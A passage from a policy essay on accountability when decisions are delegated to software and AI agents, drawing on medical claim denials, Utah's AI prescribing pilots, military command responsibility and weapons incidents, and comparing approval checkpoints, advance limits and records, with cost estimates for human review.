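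At that speed, a signature shows only that the doctor trusted the list. The list may have been right nearly every time, and a doctor who had studied it could defend it, but could not tell a patient why it made sense in their case. If insurers want software to decide simple claims, it would be better for a senior doctor to sign the list itself and answer for how often it is wrong. The patients suing Cigna argue that California law does not allow this, because it requires each claim to be examined individually.

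The courts have not yet decided whether they are right. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed, but found that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of them had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), so two remain.

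Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. By the time of the stipulation, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, several of its witnesses had given evidence, and it had chosen two people to testify on its behalf in this case and a similar one in Connecticut. Named people are therefore now having to explain PxDx, but to lawyers instead of the patients, and three years after the first complaint.

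California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

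The law rightly gives the decision to a doctor but sets no minimum time for making it. A doctor who signed fifty denials a minute could hardly have considered any patient's history, yet each signature would look the same as one given after a careful review. A regulator could tell the two apart if insurers had to record which parts of the patient's file the doctor opened before signing.

### Standing orders

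A doctor can also honestly authorize treatment without seeing the patient, through a standing order, which is a mandate in nearly every respect. The doctor signs instructions in advance, and nurses or pharmacists then treat anyone who meets the stated conditions. Clinics often give flu vaccines this way.

The UK's version, the patient group direction, has unusually clear rules. A pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign it, and the organization responsible for the service must authorize it. It must state the medicine and dose, which patients qualify and which are excluded, when the professional should seek further advice from a doctor, and when the direction expires. A nurse working under the direction can't pass the task to someone else, so there is no chain of delegation to trace.

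The people who sign the direction and the nurses who follow it have fairly distinct responsibilities. If the direction allows too high a dose, the people who signed it have to explain why. If a nurse vaccinates someone the direction excludes because of an allergy, the nurse has to explain that. A nurse can also notice something the direction doesn't mention, such as a patient who seems confused about what they are agreeing to, and decide to call a doctor.

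An agent in the nurse's place would stop only for conditions that someone had written down or that it happened to recognize, and it could not answer for missing one. The doctor who signs a standing order for an agent therefore takes on much of the responsibility the nurse used to have. For this to be fair, the doctor needs better evidence of how the agent behaves than they would need for a trained nurse, who can lose a licence.

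### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing such an arrangement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

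The limits resemble those of a patient group direction. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The system must block patients or refer them to a human if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne or a known reason not to use the drugs. Patients can also ask for a physician at any time. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says that patients who don't improve also go to one of the company's clinicians.

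Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The first two columns below follow the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and the third shows who could most fairly be asked to explain a bad prescription.

| Stage | Review by physicians | Who should explain a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, for at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | The two physicians who approved it |
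| Up to 500 patients, for at least eight weeks | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Whoever set the AI's limits, and the reviewer if they missed the problem or acted late |
| From then on | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect and every case the AI refers to a human | Whoever set the AI's limits and decided that a sample was enough |

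On paper, a physician is answerable throughout, because every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, the "prescriber of record". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes the company, Nolla, "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, bars it from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service, and requires it to have insurance or cover the risk itself. The company can therefore pay for harm while the physician explains the prescription, and Ms Okafor's hospital should divide the two duties the same way.

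How much the physician can explain depends on how much control they have. In its answers about other pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, the office says that a physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". If the prescriber of record wrote Nolla's protocol, and can change it or suspend the AI, their position is much like that of a doctor who signs a standing order. If the company only needs a licence number to put on the prescriptions, the physician is a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they did not control.

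A less obvious weakness of the first stage is that both physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, so each is doing a primed check even though they work independently of each other. They will probably agree with the AI more often than if they had chosen a treatment first, and Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians to move to the next stage. Utah would get a better measure if at least one of them decided from the photographs and questionnaire alone.

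The company must also have had no serious adverse events, but 100 patients are too few for this to be very reassuring. Even if the true rate of serious harm were 3%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. After 500 patients without serious harm, the same reasoning would rule out rates above roughly 0.6%, which is probably good enough for acne creams, though not for drugs that can kill.

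Sampling in the third stage can miss rare mistakes for a long time. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and three of them are bad. A 10% sample has about a 27% chance of catching at least one bad prescription in a month and about an 85% chance over six months, assuming the reviewer recognizes a bad prescription on seeing it. The rule that physicians review every side effect helps, but only with harm that patients report.

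In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for common chronic conditions. The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The board's 11 doctors said nobody had consulted them, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still approving every renewal. A physician was still approving each one in July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon.

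Physicians originally had to check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in advance, but the state now requires this for the first 250 in each group of medications. This is a clear improvement, since 240 good decisions about blood pressure pills would be little evidence of good decisions about antidepressants. The board also now has a working group that reviews proposals for new pilots.

In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), pharmacy professor David Nau says that Doctronic's physician will still appear as the prescriber once the AI decides renewals alone. He also worries that the patient's regular doctor may not find out about the renewal. A prescription could then be renewed under the name of a physician who has never met the patient, without giving the doctor who knows the patient best a chance to object. Doctronic could fix part of this by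 notifying the regular doctor of every renewal.

### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

Physicians who sign off after seeing an AI system's result also have to consider how a jury would view a disagreement with it. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50.0% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had missed it too, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

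Some of this difference is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker when warnings are often wrong, and participants took this into account once they knew the error rate. When the researchers told them that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

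A radiologist has a strong incentive to agree with the AI, because wrongly dismissing a flag leaves a record of the warning they rejected, while nobody sues over a dismissed false alarm. The safest course for the radiologist is to order more tests after every flag. If half the flags are false, half of the flagged patients would have tests they didn't need.

A follow-up study published in March 2026 suggests that the order in which radiologists work also affects jurors' verdicts. Researchers divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without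 the AI and then again with the warning.

The patient is no better off in the second version, so a hospital that adopts double reading should do so because the first reading is an independent check, not just to impress jurors. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that double reading takes more time, and thought each practice would have to weigh that for itself. Both experiments used short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they decide.

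A hospital that records every warning its AI gives should also record how often those warnings turn out to be false. Otherwise, if a patient's lawyer shows that the doctor overrode a correct warning, the doctor cannot show how many false ones came before it.

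## Delegated authority in military command

A general may have to answer for what thousands of soldiers did in places the general never visited. Since 1945, courts have been working out when that is fair, and they have not required the general to have foreseen each act.

### Answering for other people's crimes

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The best-known early case concerned Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines when troops there massacred civilians in 1944 and 1945. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops, without finding that he had ordered the killings. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946, and the army hanged him that month.

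Yamashita said he had not known of his troops' atrocities. Justice Frank Murphy objected in a dissent that American forces had done all they could to break up Yamashita's command and communications, and had then blamed him for losing control. A commander in that position may have formal authority without knowing what his troops are doing or being able to stop them.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power. The court's judges disagree about how much a commander must do. In 2016 trial judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Two years later the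 appeals judges acquitted him by three to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

Civilian superiors face a more lenient test than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. A manager who never looked at the reports might therefore escape liability, though an officer might not.

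### Machines are not subordinates

Lawyers disagree about whether command responsibility covers a weapon that picks its own targets. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, argued that it does not. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to crimes that forces commit, and a crime normally requires intent. A machine has no intent in the legal sense, so when it kills civilians, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could have prevented, and the commander cannot punish the machine.

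One reply is that the doctrine isn't needed, because using a weapon is the commander's own act. An officer who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers has launched an unlawful attack. That covers the worst cases, but prosecutors usually have to prove more than carelessness for a war crime. An officer who should have known that the weapon was unreliable, but didn't know, might be guilty of nothing, although the same officer could go to prison for ignoring signs that soldiers were about to commit a massacre.

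In 2017, the law professor Peter Margulies proposed closing this gap by extending command responsibility to machines. Commanders would owe what he calls "dynamic diligence", which includes regularly reviewing what the weapon does and adjusting its settings. This keeps the most useful part of Article 28. Commanders can look for and act on warning signs about a program as they would about a soldier, and they can withdraw the weapon instead of punishing it.

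The gap is limited to criminal guilt, which was also Sparrow's main concern when he asked whom it would be just to punish. Even if no one proves a crime, an inquiry can require the officer to explain the decision to use the weapon, and a superior can remove the officer from command.

### How armed forces delegate force

Most commanders issue rules of engagement instead of approving every shot. These orders say against whom, where and in what circumstances their forces may use force. Officers lower down may add restrictions but may not loosen the rules they received, so authority shrinks as it passes down the chain, much as it does under attenuation. Soldiers generally keep the right to defend themselves, which is one reason so many mistakes are made in self-defence.

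| Military practice | How it works | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Forces may act within stated limits without asking | Mandate |
| Engagement authority | Only an officer of a stated rank or post may order a given kind of attack | Checkpoint with a named approver |
| Escalation threshold | An attack with more expected civilian deaths than a set number goes to a higher officer | Condition in a mandate that returns the decision to a person |
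| Supervised automatic fire | The system fires unless an operator stops it | Countdown that the user can cancel |

An escalation threshold does little if the person who must approve always agrees. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Michael Gordon of The New York Times, US air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. As with Claude Code's users, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since officers may have proposed only the strikes they could justify. A threshold like this also gives planners a reason to keep their estimates at or below 30 deaths.

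Supervised automatic fire works like the countdown that Yan suggests for reversible acts, but armed forces use it for irreversible ones. They justify this by the need for speed, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and waiting for a human to answer could kill the crew. That justification is much weaker when the target might have people in it.

### A correct system and a mistaken crew

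On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed away from the airport and picked up its civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

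The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude. Operators could read it on a smaller screen, but only as a number, so they had to compare readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had led the crew to see what they expected, and recommended improving the display.

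Rogers told the admiral commanding the regional task force that he intended to fire, and the admiral agreed. But the admiral was relying on the cruiser's description of the aircraft, so his approval provided little independent check. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, had judged from his own ship's data that the aircraft was not a threat. He later said he had assumed that the Aegis cruiser's crew must know something he didn't.

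The investigation concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. The Navy disciplined nobody, and in 1990 it gave him a medal for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Rogers explained his actions mostly to the Navy, which was not a very reliable forum. In 1992 William Crowe, who had been the country's top military officer, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, contradicting earlier official statements.

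The ship's records worked much better than its chain of approval. Aegis had stored what its sensors detected and which buttons the operators pressed, so the investigators could show that the aircraft had been climbing, regardless of what the crew remembered. They could then ask why a correct reading had not reached the captain, a question about the display's designers as well as its users.

### A mistaken system and a trusting crew

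Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread correct information from their system, Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war trusted a system that was wrong. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, classifies objects on its radar and recommends which to shoot down, or fires by itself in automatic mode. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

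The Ministry of Defence's published summary of the British inquiry lists several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing this kind of missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see its headquarters' wider picture of friendly aircraft. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

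On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the soldiers saw what looked like an incoming missile and got an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot. Designers of any checkpoint should make that impossible, for example by requiring a separate approval that a change of mode cannot replace.

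The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system had operated too automatically for the conditions and called for more operator control. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine enemy missiles. At those numbers, a system that misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile would raise about four false alarms for every nine real attacks.

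Neither published summary blamed a named individual. That seems right for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had the authority to fire but almost no means of checking whether they should. It is less satisfactory for the people above them, who decided to put the battery into service before its communications equipment arrived and approved the classification criteria. They had weeks or years to think, and a public inquiry could have named them and asked them to defend those decisions.

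### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that in the first weeks of the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had accepted this practice even though it knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

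The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were few and anonymous, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records.

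If their account is accurate, reviewing all 37,000 people at that speed would have taken about 206 hours of staff time. It would have caught very few of the mistakes, because confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether he is the right person. Like Cigna's doctors, the reviewers would mostly have been signing off on a list. The people to question would be whoever decided that a list with a known 10% error rate was accurate enough to use for killing people, and whoever allowed so little time to check it.

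### Who defers to an AI system

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how readily people defer to AI. For their experiment, they recruited 9,000 adults from nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. After some practice, participants had to say whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

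People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

This suggests that a short training course could make matters worse by giving officers enough knowledge to trust a system but not enough to doubt it. The experiment did not test that directly, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Trained crews may do better, but the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the machine.

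### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. This is close to a mandate that returns the decision to a person when the weapon cannot stay within those limits.

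Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Horowitz, who worked on the policy's revision as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that senior reviewers still made the final decision, while a new working group would gather the information they needed. But a Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need, so, as Breaking Defense points out, either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

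Congress requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any waiver and to identify the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver provision among the notable parts of the defense authorization act for 2026. Each waiver then has an official who signed it and committees that can ask why, although the committees may learn of it only after the weapon is in use.

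The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rapid update, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a 90-day mandate to rewrite the policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reports the resulting deadline in early September. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The concern about testing is valid even if the directive keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an officer can hardly judge when to use a weapon without knowing how it fails.

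The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants vendors to accept "any lawful use". If they do, it will have a poor case for blaming a vendor when a model fails in a use the vendor wanted to prohibit.

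The Pentagon plans to create a separate command for autonomous weapons. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported the plan on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it. A single command could make it easier to say who answers for how these weapons perform. It could also split responsibility between the officers who supply the weapons and those who use them, so the Pentagon should decide early which of them can suspend a faulty system.

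### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. On 4 September 2026 its group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

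A system like the one Abraham describes would probably fall outside that wording, because an officer approved each strike, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on it. EJIL: Talk! also notes that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next. If an armed force cannot say in advance what a system consists of, it will struggle to name the person who answers for that system before it is used.

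An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. It proposed limits on the types of target a weapon may attack on its own, how long and where it may operate, and how many attacks it may make. These are the fields of a mandate, including the limit on the total, which Ms Okafor left out. The draft also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and that states should take measures against automation bias.

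The final text is weaker in places. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a meeting held a week after the report was adopted. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report still covered human judgment and control, as well as responsibility and accountability.

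Countries read those words differently. Russia told the same meeting that states should choose their own forms of human control. Türkiye said, in another UN transcript, that the language created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", because a government might otherwise argue that control by software was enough.

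In November the treaty's review conference agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one member can stop an agreement.

### Securing accountability or assigning blame

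Defenders of the American position think existing law assigns responsibility to the right people. As the Lieber Institute describes the argument, commanders set the mission's limits, operators monitor the weapon and step in when necessary, and legal advisers review it before anyone uses it. The right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. A system that shoots down drones over open sea needs less than one that searches for targets in a city, and a fixed standard could slow a defence enough to make it fail. Too much attention to technical control might also distract from the people who made the decisions. On this view, an operator need not have foreseen each act, so the argument fits well with holding people answerable for the decision to delegate.

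Critics reply that the person who approves may have decided very little. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a company's summary of a research paper, argues that AI has already chosen which data and sensors to rely on before the operator sees a recommendation. An analysis on the legal website Just Security says operators can play a real role by guiding, observing and stopping a weapon, but warns that an interface that hides uncertainty makes intervention "more symbolic than substantive". *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, concludes that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Even the Lieber Institute, which is sympathetic to the American view, accepts that a flexible standard can turn into nominal oversight when operators face a flood of targets.

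The critics are right about operators who have a minute or less to decide, but they sometimes write as though only the operator could be held answerable. The directive's central requirement is also weak because it tells designers to allow human judgment, and a weapon can comply even if its crew never has time to exercise any. Other parts of the directive require people to use these weapons with care, but the word "appropriate" lets a commander say afterwards that whatever judgment took place was enough.

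A government could make a requirement for human approval harder to abuse by having commanders state beforehand, for each kind of weapon and mission, how long an operator will have, what the screen will show and how many targets one person may handle in an hour. The commander who signed the statement would answer for it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado met the requirement that a human approve the attack, but this rule would also have required an officer to sign a statement that one minute was long enough for a crew that could not see the wider air picture.

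## Choosing between approval, limits and records

If a commander must state beforehand how long an operator will have to judge each target, someone has to decide which judgments a person can usefully make in that time. Ms Okafor's hospital faces the same decision about its purchasing agent. It can seek her approval for an action, limit the agent in advance, or keep a record and question her later.

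| | Checkpoint | Mandate | Delegation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it operates | Just before one act | On every act until it expires or someone withdraws it | During the act, though people mostly use it afterwards |
| What it gives the answerable person | Power to stop the act, and knowledge of it if the prompt is good | Authority with clear limits, and power to rule out acts beforehand | Knowledge of what happened and who authorized it |
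| Main cost | The reviewer's time, and delay | The work of writing good limits, and useful acts blocked | Loss of privacy, and the time to read it |
| Typical failure | The reviewer approves without checking | The limits allow something nobody wanted | Nobody reads it, or it leads only to an account name |
| Across organizations | The other firm must be able to verify that the approval covers this exact act | The other firm must learn the relevant limits, and hear quickly if they change | Each firm holds only part of it, so the parts must match up |

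Each mechanism makes up for some of the others' failures. A mandate keeps routine orders away from Ms Okafor, so she has time to read the few that reach her. If a bad order gets through anyway, the record shows which limit allowed it, and she can tighten that limit. The developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed already work similarly, setting limits in advance, watching the agent while it works and reviewing the result, and adjusting the mix to the risk and the deadline.

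### An act that is fast and irreversible

However, one mechanism cannot always make up for the absence of another. Suppose a dealer auctions the last ten pumps in the region during a shortage. Bidding closes two seconds after the latest bid, and the winner pays at once by a transfer that the bank cannot recall. The hospital will lose the pumps if the agent waits for Ms Okafor's approval, but if it bids without her and the dealer is a fraud, a record of the purchase will not recover the money.

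Only a limit set beforehand can prevent that loss. Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reach a general version of this conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). In their model, a firm can spend money on reviewing acts, on reversing mistakes, or on making a dangerous kind of act impossible. In one illustration, an irreversible act costing at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.6% of an agent's sessions. However much the firm spends on review, the worst 1% of sessions cost an average of at least about $29,700 each, and their simulation put the average at about $148,000. A firm that can tolerate only $2,500 has to prevent the act.

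The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible act in time. That is true of the auction, but an ordinary payment can wait until someone approves it. So the hospital should first ask whether the act has to be so fast. It might persuade the dealer to let a third party hold the money until an engineer has inspected the pumps, which would give the hospital a few days to change its mind.

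If the dealer refuses, the hospital can forbid the agent to bid, or let it bid only with dealers the hospital has vetted and up to a sum the hospital can afford to lose. That sum should cover all the hospital's agents together, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 256 agents, covering all but the worst 1% of outcomes took $153 per agent when the agents were independent and $782 when they shared a model.

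Ms Okafor could fairly be asked why she let the agent bid, since she had time to think about that decision, but not why she failed to stop a payment that took two seconds.

### When a review is worth its cost

For acts that can wait, the hospital needs some way to decide which ones are worth a person's time. A simple rule is to review an act if

chance the act is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance the reviewer notices > cost of the review.

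If one order in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong order loses $180,000, the expected loss is $180 per order. A reviewer prevents only the losses from errors they notice. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, which were 13.6% overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The error rate and the losses are illustrative.

| Loss if the act is wrong | Chance the reviewer notices | Value of the review |
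|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 13.6% | About $24 |
| $180,000 | 5% | $9 |
| $2,000 | 13.6% | About 27 cents |

If Ms Okafor's time costs $60 an hour, $24 pays for 24 minutes and 27 cents pays for 16 seconds. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent about 16 seconds on the most basic approval prompt, so reviewing the $2,000 order would only just break even.

Reviewing all four pump orders as one plan would be worth as much as reviewing them separately, at about a quarter of the cost.

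Published rules for when an agent should ask a person often leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is above 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). With a $5 review and a $180,000 loss, this rule would send Ms Okafor any order with more than a 0.003% chance of being wrong. But the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she notices only 13.6% of bad orders, the threshold for sending her an order rises to about a 0.02% chance of being wrong.

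*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does include the reviewer's reliability. Leaving aside the cost of finishing the job, its rule is to ask when

(chance the reviewer is right − chance the agent is right) × loss > cost of asking.

This is the same as the hospital's rule if the reviewer never refuses a good order, but real reviewers sometimes do. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. If Ms Okafor wrongly refuses one good order in ten, and each refusal costs $50 in delay, each review loses about $5 on average. The review worth $24 is then worth $19, the one worth $9 is worth $4, and reviewing the $2,000 order loses more than it saves.

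The hospital also shouldn't ask the agent for its own error rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight language models' implied confidence with their accuracy and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 comparisons. One model looked well calibrated on average, but its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Past orders are a better guide, but the hospital would have to check about 3,000 of them without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Until then, it should also repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic rate. At 1%, reviewing the $180,000 purchase is worth about $245.

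Improving prompts may be cheaper than adding reviews. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a detection rate of 45% with the barest prompt and 76% with the best. At those rates, reviewing the $180,000 purchase would be worth $81 and $136 respectively, and the best prompt's extra 17 seconds would cost 28 cents. However, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. A hospital should therefore test new prompts with planted errors instead of asking reviewers whether they like them.

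### What the calculation leaves out

The rule treats each review separately, although every prompt may make the reviewer less careful with the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When the reviewer saw every act, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of acts. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that extra oversight can let more dangerous acts through if reviewers tire this way.

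Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how large this effect could be, assuming the prompts caused the whole decline in detection. Suppose Ms Okafor reviews fifty $2,000 orders before the $180,000 one, and her chance of noticing a problem falls from 17% to 5%. Reviewing the large order is then worth $9 instead of about $31. The fifty small reviews save at most $17 in total, which is less than the $22 loss on the large order, so they make the hospital worse off even if her time is free.

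One remedy is to set a maximum load for each reviewer, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when a decision involves more than avoiding losses. Suppose the hospital runs short of pumps and an agent could allocate them with slightly fewer mistakes than a senior nurse. A patient who goes without may still be owed a decision by someone who considered their case and can explain it. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if a model treats a prohibition as a large penalty, a large enough benefit will make the forbidden act permissible.

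The hospital can reserve a few such decisions for people without reserving every purchase. Someone who cares only about how many patients do well would still let the agent decide, and that view has some merit, because insisting on a human could lead to deaths. If the hospital does reserve these decisions, it would have to give people enough time to consider each case, which a nurse can't do by signing the agent's list in a second.

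### Sorting acts by risk

A hospital can't do this calculation for every tool call, so it has to sort acts into groups beforehand. The four things that matter most are whether someone can undo the act, how much damage it could do, how unfamiliar it is, and whether it affects people outside the arrangement.

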